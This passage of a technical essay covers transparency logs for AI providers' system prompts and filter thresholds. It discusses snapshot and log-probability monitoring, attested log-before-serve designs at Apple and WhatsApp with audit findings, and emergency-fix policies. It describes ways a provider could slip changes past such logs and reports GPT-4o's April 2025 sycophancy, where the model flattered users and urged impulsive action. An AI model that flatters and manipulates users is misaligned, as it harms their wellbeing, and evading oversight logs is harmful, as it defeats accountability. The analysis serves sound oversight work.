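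The provider does leave a record, which may deter it. Daily snapshots at a known hour would leave no record of a change made and reversed between them. Random snapshots are better. If they come once a day on average, a six-hour change has a 22% chance of being caught, and a provider that tries it ten times has a 92% chance of being caught at least once. But this works only if an outsider chooses the moment and can see the real configuration, because a provider that takes its own snapshots can wait until the old prompt is back.

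Designers of encrypted messaging have studied this attack. In these systems a server tells Alice's phone which encryption key belongs to Bob, and a dishonest server could substitute its own key and read her messages. Some designs publish the whole directory of keys at fixed intervals called epochs. (WhatsApp's ledger for its AI servers also works in epochs.) The server can hand out a false key just after an epoch begins and restore the real one before the next. *Automatic Detection of Fake Key Attacks in Secure Messaging* (2022) proposes two defences:

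- The system allows at most one key change per person per epoch. The server then cannot restore Bob's real key in time, and the false one has to appear in the next published directory.
- Alice's phone keeps a history of Bob's keys. When the server restores the real key, the phone notices a key it has seen before. Because the server signed each answer, Alice also has proof of the fraud.

A configuration log could adopt the first rule by allowing one change per setting per checkpoint. If checkpoints came every minute, a provider that made a mistake would wait at most a minute to undo it, but with daily checkpoints it might have to leave a harmful prompt running until the next day. The paper's justification for its limit is that people rarely change their keys, but providers change system prompts more often. So the rule is practical only for a log that already has frequent checkpoints.

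The second defence doesn't transfer well because users never receive the prompt. A provider could attach a signed hash of the configuration to each answer, and users who kept those hashes could later check that they were all in the log. This would expose a provider that briefly served an unlogged change, but a dishonest provider could avoid detection by attaching the hash of the old configuration.

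### What people can do with a late entry

A late log entry is still useful because outsiders can sometimes detect a change without a log, but they can't tell what it was. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses where developers can reach a model). They recorded the probabilities that each model gave to the first word fragment of its reply. Because these probabilities vary between requests, the researchers compared averages over two adjacent windows of 24 requests and flagged only large changes.

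The researchers found 37 suspected changes in more than four months, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. With a dated log, even one a week behind, the researchers could have looked for an entry matching each suspected change.

This kind of monitoring is also poor at detecting brief changes. A change that lasts six hours affects only six of the 24 requests in a window, so it moves the average by a quarter of its real effect. Chauvin and colleagues required a shift of at least 1.0 on their scale, so they would not have flagged a six-hour change with a real effect of 2.0, which would register as 0.5. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large marketplace provided. *Token-Efficient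 Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a successor that uses only the text of the replies and was tried on 131 endpoints. It would work on more services, but it still could not reveal a prompt or a threshold.

Even providers have trouble matching symptoms to causes. When Anthropic investigated faults in its service in 2025, its privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, and reports seemed to contradict each other because some users got bad answers while others got normal ones. Outside investigators would have the same difficulty during any gradual rollout. Halfway through a steady rollout, they could infer from a dated log entry only that a given answer had an even chance of coming from the new configuration.

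Late entries also help people get redress. If a faulty filter blocks a customer's account on Monday, the customer can use a log entry published on Thursday to ask for a refund or a review, and the three-day delay doesn't weaken the request. A lawyer can still use the entry for the same purpose a year later.

Researchers can use late log entries to correct evaluations. Someone who tested a model on Tuesday may learn on Thursday that the provider changed the prompt halfway through the test, and can then separate the two sets of results or rerun the test. If the log reliably shows every change within a time D, a researcher who waits D after the last test before publishing will know about any change that affected the results. Snapshots can't guarantee this, however long the researcher waits. D is one minute for a fast log and one day for a slow one, and most research can tolerate either delay.

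A log entry published after a change has ended can't warn the people it affected. A developer who knew that the model now refused certain security questions could have switched to another model for the afternoon, and a user who knew about a biased prompt could have discounted the answers. With a late entry, both can only review what they have already done. Late entries also make testing harder. An outsider can give an old system prompt to the same model if the provider still offers it, but can't rebuild the classifier, routing and inference engine that were in use at the time.

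To be tested while it is live, a change must last at least D + M, where D is the logging latency and M is the time a monitor needs to notice the entry and test the service. The share of changes that last this long is e^(−(D+M)/L), where L is the mean lifetime of a change. The table uses a mean lifetime of six hours and assumes that testers can reach the new configuration at once.

| Logging latency | Still live after a 5-minute automatic test | Still live after a 4-hour manual test |
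|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 51% |
| 1 hour | 83% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 2% | 1% |

Cutting the latency from a day to an hour lets both kinds of monitor test a large share of changes instead of almost none. Cutting it further to a minute raises that share by 15 percentage points for an automatic monitor and by eight for a person who needs four hours.

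## Serving only what is already logged

If a provider releases a change before logging it, users can encounter the change before its entry appears, however fast the log is. Log-before-serve prevents this by requiring a valid log entry before a change can be served. Either the server won't load a configuration that has no entry, or the user's device won't send anything to a server running it. Apple and Meta have both designed AI services with such a check. They did so for privacy, so that phones would send personal data only to software that outsiders could examine, but the check also stops a change from reaching users before it is logged.

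### From build to answer

A provider could simply state which software its servers run, but users would have to take its word. Apple and Meta rely on attestation instead, in which a security processor inside the server signs a report about the software that the server started with. The report includes a measurement, which is a hash of that software. A release goes through these steps:

1. The provider builds an image, a file that contains the software and any settings stored with it.
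2. It hashes the image to get the expected measurement.
3. It submits the measurement to the log, and the log operator publishes a checkpoint that covers it.
4. The provider copies the image to its servers, together with a proof that the measurement is in the log.
5. Each server starts from the image and creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the server holds the private key that decrypts it. The security processor signs a report containing the measurement and a hash of the public key.
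6. A user's phone connects and receives the report and the log proof. It checks that a genuine processor signed the report, that the report covers the key the server is using, and that the log proof covers the same measurement.
7. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the request so that only this server can read it, and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Suppose the malware threshold from the earlier example is stored in the image. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 changes the image's measurement. In the earlier timetable, the provider submitted the entry two days after the release. Under log-before-serve, phones would have sent nothing to the changed servers until the entry existed, so there would have been no unlogged window.

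If the image instead contains only an instruction to read the threshold from a separate file on the server, staff can edit that file without changing the image. All the phone's checks still succeed, and users get the new threshold without a log entry. The rule therefore removes the unlogged window only for what the measurement covers.

Even for the measured part, the merge delay would return if the phone accepted a signed promise to publish instead of proof of publication. The measurement also describes the software only at start-up, so an engineer who could log in to a running server could edit the software without changing the measurement.

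The phone also accepts every release with a valid log entry, including old ones. A provider could log two system prompts in January and alternate between them until June without making another entry. Outsiders would know that both prompts existed, but not which one a user received on a given day.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's service handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. *Private Cloud Compute*, which Apple published before the launch, explains how the device enforces the rule. The device asks a load balancer for a set of available servers and checks each one's measurement against the releases in a public append-only log. It then encrypts the key that unlocks the request, using only the public keys of servers that pass. The load balancer and other machines along the way cannot read the request.

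Apple also tries to keep a server's software unchanged after start-up. All code must be on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that particular server, and nobody can add to the list while the server is running. The servers have no remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose logging, even though engineers normally use these to deal with outages. Apple therefore has to make a new release with a new log entry to change the code.

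It is less clear which other changes need an entry. Apple promises to log measurements of all code, but doesn't mention model files in that promise, though it gives them the same protection against tampering. In the announcement, Apple doesn't say where it keeps system prompts or filter thresholds. Editing them requires a new release if they are in the image, but may not if the servers fetch them from somewhere else.

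Apple can change some things that affect answers without a new server release. The device's request specifies the model and the settings for generating an answer, so Apple could presumably change these by updating the device. The load balancers run outside the protected servers, so if two logged releases are in service at once, Apple could move traffic from one to the other without making a log entry. Apple's log would not cover a load-balancing change like the one Anthropic made in August 2025, which sent many requests to the wrong servers.

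The log entry also comes before the software is public. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of its inclusion in the log or after relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. Suppose Apple logs a release on 1 March and starts using it the same day. Apple then has until 30 May to publish the software, or until 20 March if a relevant update becomes available that day. Logging latency is zero or negative in both cases, but the disclosure delay can be as long as 90 days.

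Until Apple publishes the software for a new release, researchers can tell that the release exists but can't examine it. The terms allow Apple to wait until a release's replacement is ready before publishing it, so outsiders might never be able to study a short-lived release while people are using it. The device refuses to use a server whose release is not in the log, but it doesn't check whether Apple has published the software on time.

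### WhatsApp's ledger

WhatsApp's Private Processing summarises unread messages and suggests replies or edits. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, requires that any attempt to weaken the service's privacy protections either stop the system or become publicly discoverable. Before sending any messages, the phone checks the server's attestation against a ledger kept by Cloudflare.

Meta hired two security companies to review the service in the first half of 2025. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 findings from 12 engineer-weeks of work. NCC Group's *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 from 115 person-days. Both teams could read Meta's source code, which ordinary users and most researchers can't.

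The ledger covers more of the configuration than Apple's announcement promises. Bakos Lang and colleagues list four kinds of entry:

- the system image, which contains the operating system
- the container image, which holds the application, and its configuration file
- the language model
- the system prompts

Meta planned to let anyone who accepted its terms download the two images. Only outside reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement can see the models and prompts, but the hashes of both are public. Other outsiders can therefore see that a prompt has changed, but not how.

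At the time of the review there were three kinds of prompt. One contained instructions for summarising long conversations and another for summarising short ones. The third contained instructions for a separate model to check that each summary met Meta's standards. Bakos Lang and colleagues read the prompts and judged them suitable for their tasks.

The phone connects to a server called the orchestrator, which passes the messages to one machine that writes the summary and another that checks it. According to Hess and colleagues, the phone verifies the log proof for the orchestrator, and the orchestrator verifies the proofs for the other two machines. Each machine also checks its model and prompt files against their proofs when it starts. The phone thus relies on logged software to apply the rule to the other machines and to the files. Meta told the reviewers that it was exploring ways to send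 the other machines' measurements to the phone as well.

| Part of the configuration | Apple | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|
| Server software | Needs a log entry | Needs a ledger entry |
| Model weights | Same tamper protection as code, but no explicit promise of a log entry | Need a ledger entry |
| System prompts | Not specified | Need a ledger entry |
| Routing between servers | No entry needed | No entry needed |

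### Old images that stayed acceptable

Both reviews found that an old log entry remained valid forever. If Meta fixed a security hole in an image and logged the new version, a dishonest engineer could still start a server from the old image, and phones would accept it because its entry was genuine. Bakos Lang and colleagues rated the missing freshness check a medium risk and listed it among their three most notable findings. Hess and colleagues put the lack of an expiry date in their lowest category.

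Meta fixed the problem by adding a timestamp to each proof and having phones reject proofs that are too old. System images now expire after three weeks, and other kinds of entry have their own expiry periods. Hess and colleagues accepted the fix but said that shorter periods would be safer. They had suggested 24 hours, with Meta republishing its entries every day.

Expiry would be useful in any configuration log because prompts, unlike certificates, have no end date. If entries expire and the provider renews only those it still needs, outsiders can tell the latest date each prompt could have been used and have fewer candidates to consider when they investigate an answer. At Claude Code's pace of 15 releases in ten days, a three-week term would leave about 30 releases acceptable at any time, compared with one or two for a one-day term.

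Short terms make the service more dependent on the log, though. If every proof expires after 24 hours and the log goes down for longer than that, phones will start rejecting compliant servers. With a three-week term, a provider that renews its proofs a week early can survive an outage of several days.

Hess and colleagues found a separate freshness problem. A server could reuse one signed attestation report for any number of connections. An attacker who broke into a server once and copied its private key could have kept impersonating it from another machine, even though the report described good software. The reviewers rated this a high risk. Meta fixed it by including in each report a random number that the phone chooses for that connection.

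### Checks that did not stop the service

A log-before-serve rule works only if a failed check prevents the server from answering. In tests, Hess and colleagues altered a file so that it no longer matched its logged hash. The checking program detected the mismatch, printed an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway, and users had no way to tell.

The cause was a small mistake in the start-up settings, which ran the check before the main service but did not make the service depend on the result. An engineer could have swapped in unlogged model weights or system prompts, and the service would have used them. The reviewers rated the problem a low risk. Meta added the missing dependency, and further testing showed that the main service no longer starts if the check fails.

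Hess and colleagues also found that phones did not check which of Meta's logs a proof came from. Meta had test logs that nobody monitored and that had few restrictions on who could add entries. An engineer could have logged a malicious image there and used the proof on a real server. This would have met the rule that every user's server run a logged image, but no monitor would have seen the entry. The reviewers rated this a high risk, and Meta resolved it by making phones accept proofs only from a list of trusted logs.

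The hardware's report can also be false. According to Hess and colleagues, signing keys taken from compromised AMD processors were freely available online. Anyone with such a key could sign a report containing any measurement they chose, and WhatsApp's phones did not check which processor had signed. The reviewers rated this a high risk and considered it only partly resolved. Meta now publishes a hash of the certificate for each processor it uses, so outsiders can look for keys known to be compromised. They still can't tell whether someone has tampered with a processor in Meta's data centre.

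Meta fixed the freshness, start-up and test-log problems before the service launched. All three would have been hard to notice from outside, because the service would have worked normally as long as the operator was honest.

### A ledger without linked epochs

WhatsApp's ledger is weaker than the append-only logs described earlier. Hess and colleagues explain that it stores the valid hash for each item in a series of periods called epochs. Cloudflare signs and timestamps every epoch, but no epoch depends on the one before it.

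Cloudflare could therefore show a researcher one hash for an epoch today and show someone else a different hash for the same epoch next year. The two would notice only if they compared that epoch, so they would have to compare every epoch to be sure they had seen the same history. If each epoch included a hash of the previous one, as the reviewers recommended, comparing the latest epoch would be enough. For the longer term, the reviewers suggested a Merkle tree, which would also allow short consistency proofs.

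The reviewers had been asked not to consider collusion between Cloudflare and Meta, which this issue requires, so they put it in their lowest category. It was still unresolved when they finished. Meta replied that deceiving users already required two companies to cooperate and that future versions would depend less on trust in a third party.

Bakos Lang and colleagues also noticed that Meta's documents referred to inclusion proofs, although the system did not appear to use a Merkle tree. Its proof was a hash with Cloudflare's signature, and Cloudflare published the signed items on its server. The reviewers asked Meta to use the standard terms correctly in public documents.

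A phone that checks Cloudflare's signature can verify that Cloudflare has approved the image, but not that outsiders can already download the log entry. Hess and colleagues note that Cloudflare's staff can control both the timing of proofs and the publication of entries. If Cloudflare signed a proof at noon and published the entry at six, users could spend six hours on an image that no monitor had seen. Neither review reports that this has happened, but the phone's check would not prevent it.

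### Settings outside the measurement

When a WhatsApp server starts, its host machine supplies a disk with certificates, network addresses, log proofs and other settings that aren't in the measured image. Some of these have to differ from one machine to the next, so Meta can't put them in a shared image.

Hess and colleagues found that one settings file on this disk could make the server load any program the host supplied. Because the disk was not part of the measurement, the server would still have passed attestation while running malicious code. They rated the problem high risk. Meta resolved it by accepting only a fixed list of settings, with values of at most 50 characters that can include letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes.

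These limits keep out malicious code and most system prompts, since a value can't contain a space, but they would allow "0.70" or the name of a different model version. The review doesn't say that Meta passes a classifier threshold this way. But a provider that did could change the threshold without a new image or a ledger entry, even with the fix in place.

Meta had a similar problem. The host could give the server false descriptions of its hardware devices, which could then alter the server's memory during start-up. Meta took a different approach and added a hash of the expected descriptions to the measurement, so changing them now requires a new ledger entry. Bakos Lang and colleagues also found configuration parameters missing from the attestation report, a low-risk issue that Meta fixed. For a configuration log, including a setting in the measurement is better than restricting its values,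 because any change to it then leaves a public record.

A setting can also change its effect without changing its hash. Each model or set of prompts in WhatsApp's ledger is a folder of files. Meta hashes the contents of each file, sorts these hashes by file name in alphabetical order, and hashes the result. Meta does not hash the file names.

A folder could contain two files, "draft", which holds a biased prompt that the service ignores, and "prompt", which holds the approved one. An engineer renames "prompt" to "unused", then "draft" to "prompt". The biased text still comes first alphabetically, so the folder's hash is the same. The service now reads the biased prompt, but the ledger shows no change.

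Hess and colleagues describe the same trick with an unused file that becomes the model. They rated the risk low, and the problem remained unresolved. The engineer can use only text that was in the folder when Meta logged it, so an outside reviewer could have seen it, but might have paid little attention to a file that the service didn't use. Meta replied that its code reviews and access controls made the attack harder. The reviewers proposed packing each folder, including file names, into one archive file and hashing the archive.

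### When outsiders can read the image

A log entry made before release has limited value if outsiders can't get the software it refers to. Meta promised to publish hashes and images of WhatsApp's server software but gave no deadline. Hess and colleagues called on Meta to commit to a maximum delay between adding an image to the log and releasing it. If Meta had to hold an image back, for example because of an unannounced security flaw, they wanted an independent reviewer to examine it and publish the result.

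System images expire after three weeks, so a longer maximum delay would let Meta withhold an image until phones no longer accepted it. Researchers could still use the image to investigate past behaviour, but any warning would come too late.

Outsiders may also find the published image hard to understand. Hess and colleagues reported that nobody outside Meta could rebuild the images from public source code and check that the hashes matched. A researcher therefore has to study the compiled programs, in which a change to a single instruction could hide a back door. The reviewers rated this a high risk. By the end of the review, Meta had tightened its controls over what went into the images, but outsiders still could not rebuild them, so the reviewers called the problem partially resolved.

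The system was measured against a standard of "eventual transparency", which allows Meta's servers to contain malicious code as long as someone is likely to discover it eventually. Log-before-serve therefore ensures that a provider cannot later deny having made a release, but not that anybody approved the change before users received it.

### What the rule costs

The log itself would add only seconds to a release. The phone doesn't need to contact the log, because the server stores the proof and sends it when the phone connects.

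Rebuilding and restarting take much longer. If a threshold is part of a measured image, engineers can't change it with a configuration push. They have to build a new image and restart every server. If a provider has 1,000 servers and restarts 50 at a time, with each group taking ten minutes, the change takes more than three hours to reach all of them. That delay matters little for a change the provider planned to introduce over a day, but it is serious if the old threshold is letting dangerous requests through.

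Neither review measured how long a WhatsApp release takes. The start-up settings that Hess and colleagues examined allowed a server up to 30 minutes to load its model and prompt files and check their proofs before timing out, but the usual time may have been far shorter.

Meta was already looking for a way to reduce the delay. Hess and colleagues reviewed an internal proposal to separate the application from the operating system and measure each on its own. One aim was to keep building and measuring the system image from delaying application updates. Outside researchers would also not have to examine the operating system again after an application update. NCC Group's later list of ledger entries shows the container image separately from the system image, so Meta seems to have adopted at least part of the plan.

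This arrangement weakens the attestation because the processor measures only the operating system, which reports the application it has loaded. A malicious application that broke out of its container could falsify that report. Hess and colleagues recommended that the operating system refuse to load any application without a valid log proof, so that a malicious application would at least have a log entry that researchers could find.

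Prompts and thresholds could work the same way. The measured software could accept a new threshold while running, but only if it came with a recent proof from the log. A change from 0.80 to 0.70 would then need a log entry but no new image or restart, and could reach every server within seconds. The software would also have to reject older thresholds, or staff could switch back to 0.80 without a new entry.

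Without such a fast route, engineers have a reason to keep the settings they change most often outside the measurement. The reviews don't report that Meta did this to save time. But a log that covers the operating system and not the thresholds would record many changes that users never notice and miss some that they do notice.

### Services without attested hardware

Most chat services could apply part of the rule on ordinary servers. The program that runs the model could load a system prompt only if it had a valid log proof, much as WhatsApp's machines check their files at start-up. This would have hindered the employee who bypassed xAI's review to edit Grok's prompt in May 2025, because the edit would also have needed a log entry. Monitors could have seen that entry before users received the new answers.

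The program would have to check every fixed piece of text just before it reached the model. If it checked only the approved prompt file, it would miss text from elsewhere, such as the old instructions that resurfaced in Grok in July 2025. It could not hash the whole input, because that also contains the user's message and perhaps the date, which change each time.

On ordinary servers, such a check protects against mistakes and individual employees but not against the company. Whoever controls the servers can remove the check, and without attestation, outsiders cannot verify that it is still in place. The internal audit trails that Ojewale and colleagues propose have the same limitation.

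The signed configuration hashes attached to each answer, described earlier, could still help on ordinary servers. Users could not rely on them the way a phone relies on attestation, but each false hash would be a signed statement that a whistleblower, auditor or court could later compare with the company's internal records. If the program computed the hash from the text it had just used, honest companies would also discover some of their own mistakes.

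The software on the user's side is also a problem. WhatsApp's checks run in an app that users get from Apple's or Google's store, and Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that users have to trust that app, whose source code is not public. A chat website is harder to trust because the provider sends the page's code at each visit and could leave out the check for some visitors. Businesses that connect through an API run their own software, so they could refuse unlogged configurations without relying on the provider's app. They would still need attestation to confirm that the server was running the configuration it reported.

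Suitable hardware is already on sale. WhatsApp uses AMD processors and Nvidia H100 chips, and Apple mentions attestation from Intel and Amazon. But the experience with this hardware comes from fairly small models. When NCC Group reviewed WhatsApp's service, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 produced the summaries, and each model fitted on a single chip. Bakos Lang and colleagues warned that if a model were spread over several chips, someone with physical access and special equipment might be able to read or alter the unencrypted data passing between them. This warning is relevant to the largest chat models because they need many chips, and their providers have physical access to those chips.

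A provider could start with one attested server that adds the system prompt and applies the filter thresholds, and leave the model on ordinary machines. Users' software could then refuse any prompt or threshold not in the log. The ordinary machines could still add instructions or run a different model, so the unlogged window would disappear only for changes made on the attested server.

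## Emergency patches and delayed disclosure

Under log-before-serve, a fix for a harmful change has to wait to be logged like any other change. A provider could reasonably ask for an exemption to serve urgent fixes first and log them afterwards.

### The case for an exemption

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about their mental health. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them had sent the affected model one message a week, every minute of delay after OpenAI knew it was faulty would have meant about 50,000 more answers from it.

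A late log entry does less damage than a late fix. An investigator can use an entry almost as well if it arrives an hour late, but a fix delayed by an hour can't undo what people did on the model's advice in the meantime.

An exemption matters most when the log isn't working. Without one, an outage would keep a harmful configuration in service until somebody repaired the log. An attacker who found a way past a filter could knock the log offline to stop the provider from closing the gap. Something similar has happened by accident at the software-signing service Sigstore, whose *Temporary Disruption of Fulcio/CT Logs* (2024) reports that a locked database table stopped users from getting new signing certificates until an engineer stepped in.

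### Seconds for the log, hours for the rest

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its staff monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a post of 29 April in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that all free users were back on the old version but paying users were not.

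The prompt fix therefore came about three days after the first users got the update. The table shows how much longer that fault and three others described below would have lasted if their fixes had also needed to wait for a log.

| Fault | First harm to main fix | Added by a 3-second wait | Added by a 1-minute wait | Added by a 24-hour wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 3 days | 0.001% | 0.02% | 33% |
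| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | 78 minutes | 0.06% | 1.3% | 1,800% |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | 182 minutes | 0.03% | 0.5% | 790% |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | 25 minutes | 0.2% | 4% | 5,800% |

Waiting three seconds for a log to publish would barely lengthen even the shortest fault, but waiting 24 hours would have made a 25-minute fault last more than a day. Providers therefore need an exemption from a slow log, but rarely from a fast one that is working.

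Noticing a fault and deciding how to respond takes much longer. Before the GPT-4o release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company went ahead because its evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

OpenAI also admitted that it left the update unannounced because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes gave too little detail. Users who noticed the flattery could have connected it with a change on 24 April if a log entry had carried that date. OpenAI could also have logged the fix without delaying it much. The rollback took a day, so an entry submitted at the start would have been public before most users were back on the old model.

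### Fast pushes that caused the emergency

The security company CrowdStrike runs a program called a sensor on its customers' computers to detect attacks. In 2024 it released new sensor software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not release its detection rules, which it classed as configuration data rather than code, in stages.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released new rules that crashed Windows computers. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the rule format, which had 21 fields, and the sensor, which supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted any value in the last field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing one. One of the new rules required a specific value there, which made the sensor try to read memory past the end of its list. The program that checked new rules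 passed the faulty one because it was written to expect 21 values.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, but that didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. Ten days after the withdrawal, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released this update "as part of regular operations", to collect data on possible new attack techniques. CrowdStrike had built a fast route to keep up with attackers and was using it for routine work rather than to respond to an emergency.

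Cloudflare also had a fast route for changes that help it keep up with attackers. Its network carries traffic for many websites, and a machine learning model scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a settings file that Cloudflare rebuilds every five minutes. According to Cloudflare's postmortem of its outage on 18 November 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025), engineers changed some database permissions at 11:05 UTC, and after that the query that builds the file returned duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features but now listed more than the software's limit of 200, and servers returned errors from 11:28.

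Engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, happened to fail at the same time. They were not confident that the file was the trigger until 13:37. They deployed an older copy at 14:30, and all services were working again by 17:06.

Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software got wrong scores instead of errors. Every request received a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked likely bots turned away many real visitors. An AI provider's safety classifier could fail in the same way, leaving the service running but suddenly refusing more requests.

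On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its engineers were releasing the protective change gradually when they found that an internal testing tool couldn't handle it. They switched the tool off through a different system, which updates every server within seconds. They were following an established emergency procedure, but nobody had used it on that type of rule before, and it triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. For 25 minutes, the bug affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

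A log would not have prevented any of these failures, because an entry doesn't show whether a change works. Staged releases would have limited them, so a fix that is exempt from logging should still be tested and rolled out gradually. If a provider tries an urgent fix on 1% of its traffic for even five minutes, the entry can appear in a fast log long before the trial ends.

CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for its detection rules, and Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes gradually, with automatic rollback. Before Cloudflare had finished its work to make changes safer, that work caused an outage on 20 February 2026, which Cloudflare (2026) traces to a change meant to automate a task that staff had done by hand.

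### When the log is down

Since March 2024, Chrome has required nearly every function of a Certificate Transparency log to be available 99% of the time, measured over 90 days. Ibarra Lopez (2023), in *New availability requirements for logs trusted by Chrome*, acknowledged that several logs were struggling to stay available. A log that just meets the standard is down for 7.2 hours per 30 days. Two such logs that fail independently are down at the same time for 1% of that, or about 4.3 minutes.

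A small amount of shared downtime greatly increases this figure. Suppose a tenth of each log's downtime comes from failures that hit both logs. Those failures take both logs down for 43 minutes a month. The remaining downtime overlaps by chance for about another 3.5 minutes, for a total of about 47 minutes, or 11 times the figure for independent logs.

Many of Google's logs failed together for an hour in November 2018, when the company's protection against floods of traffic blocked requests to them. *Temporary outage of Google CT Logs* (Belvin, 2018) explains that Google had combined the traffic of several logs under one label without raising the limit for that label, and its own scheduled jobs then pushed the total over the limit. Chrome required every certificate to have a promise from a Google log at the time, so Let's Encrypt submitted to two of them, but both failed at once.

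Chrome later dropped the Google requirement (O'Brien, 2022, *Chrome CT Policy Update*). Hardenize commented that the change removed a single point of failure in theory, but that in practice the system still needed more log operators.

The 2018 outage also shows that official availability figures can be too high. The flood protection blocked 85% of requests but let through the steady traffic from Google's own compliance monitor, so measured availability stayed above 99%. Clients that retried rapidly were blocked more often. A release system that kept resubmitting an urgent fix could get itself blocked in the same way.

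Google requires log operators to declare that they are organisationally independent of one another, but they can still rent servers from the same cloud company. On 20 October 2025, a fault in one region of Amazon's cloud stopped a Let's Encrypt log called Twig from accepting entries for 2 hours and 18 minutes. McPherrin (2025) reports in *Let's Encrypt Twig Outage* that the organisation's production logs ran in several regions and kept working.

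Monthly averages also hide long outages. Ayer lists five outages that lasted for days, and in 2023 a slow database recovery kept three logs down for weeks. A provider with an urgent fix could not wait that long for a log to come back.

A log can also accept entries that nobody can read. In September 2025, most attempts to read two logs run by the certificate authority DigiCert failed for at least a day. Ayer (2025), in *Wyvern 2025h2 and Sphinx 2025h2 get-entries outage*, complained that during the outage the logs had signed tens of millions of promises to log certificates that monitors couldn't see. Several DigiCert logs had also had trouble in March 2025. Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, acknowledged a backlog, and Chrome's team asked DigiCert to stop accepting certificates in two of the logs. An AI provider that relied on such a promise could claim to have logged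 its fix while outsiders couldn't read the entry.

The newsletter Feisty Duck calls this dependence on logs a terrifying bottleneck for certificate authorities, but had not yet seen any global availability problems.

### Four designs for urgent fixes

A provider can log fallback configurations in advance, such as the previous model and prompt, a stricter filter threshold, or a version with a misused tool switched off. In an emergency it can switch to one of these immediately, even if every log is down, without giving users an unlogged configuration. Two of the fixes described above would have qualified as logged fallbacks, since OpenAI went back to an older model and Cloudflare to an older file. OpenAI's Sunday-night prompt change probably would not have, because staff seem to have written it in response to the fault.

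A provider could abuse this design by logging so many fallbacks that outsiders learn almost nothing from the entries. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible combinations, and a provider that had registered them all could move between them for months. To prevent this, the rules could limit the number of fallbacks, make them expire, and require a new entry soon after each change that records when it happened.

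Fallbacks also need regular testing so that operators find faults before an emergency. On 7 April 2026 Cloudflare held a drill in which more than 200 staff practised its emergency procedures, including backup ways to reach 18 key services.

The provider could deploy an unforeseen fix first and log it within a short deadline, such as an hour. The entry would be marked as an emergency and state when the first user received the fix. This works during a log outage, and it limits the unlogged window to an hour if the provider follows the rule. To enforce part of the rule in software, a server might accept an unlogged configuration signed with a special emergency key, then return to a logged fallback if no proof from the log arrived within the hour.

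A dishonest provider could withdraw a change after 50 minutes and never log it, or run a series of slightly different "emergency" versions all day. The rules should require an entry for every emergency change, however brief, and limit unlogged time both per change and per day. A provider whose log was down for longer would need an extension, but it shouldn't be able to get one by switching off its own log. Outside monitors could confirm the outage from missing checkpoints, though the 2018 case shows that they might overlook some outages.

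If a change must stay secret for a time, the provider can log a hash of it at once and publish the content later. Outsiders learn immediately that a setting has changed, and the provider can't substitute a more flattering text afterwards. This doesn't help during an outage, because the log still has to accept the hash. The provider might also never publish the content, or log several hashes for one change and reveal only the one that looks best. To prevent this, each change should have exactly one hash and a publication date fixed in the entry, so that monitors can list every overdue disclosure.

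The provider could also use any of several logs, so that every fix would have an entry before release unless all the logs were down. But a provider that wanted to avoid attention would choose the log that the fewest people watched, or scatter its entries so that nobody saw them in order. A fixed list of approved logs would help, as would a duty to copy each entry to the other logs once they were available. If each entry also included a sequence number and the hash of the provider's previous entry, a monitor that found entries 41 and 43 would detect that 42 was missing.

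| Design | Can a fix go live while the log is down? | Longest unlogged window | When outsiders can read the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks logged in advance | Yes, if it is one of the fallbacks | None | Before the emergency |
| Serve first, log soon after | Yes | The deadline | By the deadline |
| Hash first, content later | No | None | On the publication date |
| Any of several logs | Yes, unless all are down | None | Before release |

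These designs work best together. A provider should use a logged fallback if it has a suitable one and a second log if it needs something new. It should serve a patch before logging it only if both options fail.

### Why a threshold needs a random value

Suppose a provider wants to keep a filter threshold of 0.80 secret for a month and logs the plain hash SHA-256(0.80). A threshold with two decimal places has only 101 possible values from 0.00 to 1.00, so an outsider can hash them all in a fraction of a second and see which result matches the log. Six decimal places would give about a million values, which a laptop can also try in seconds.

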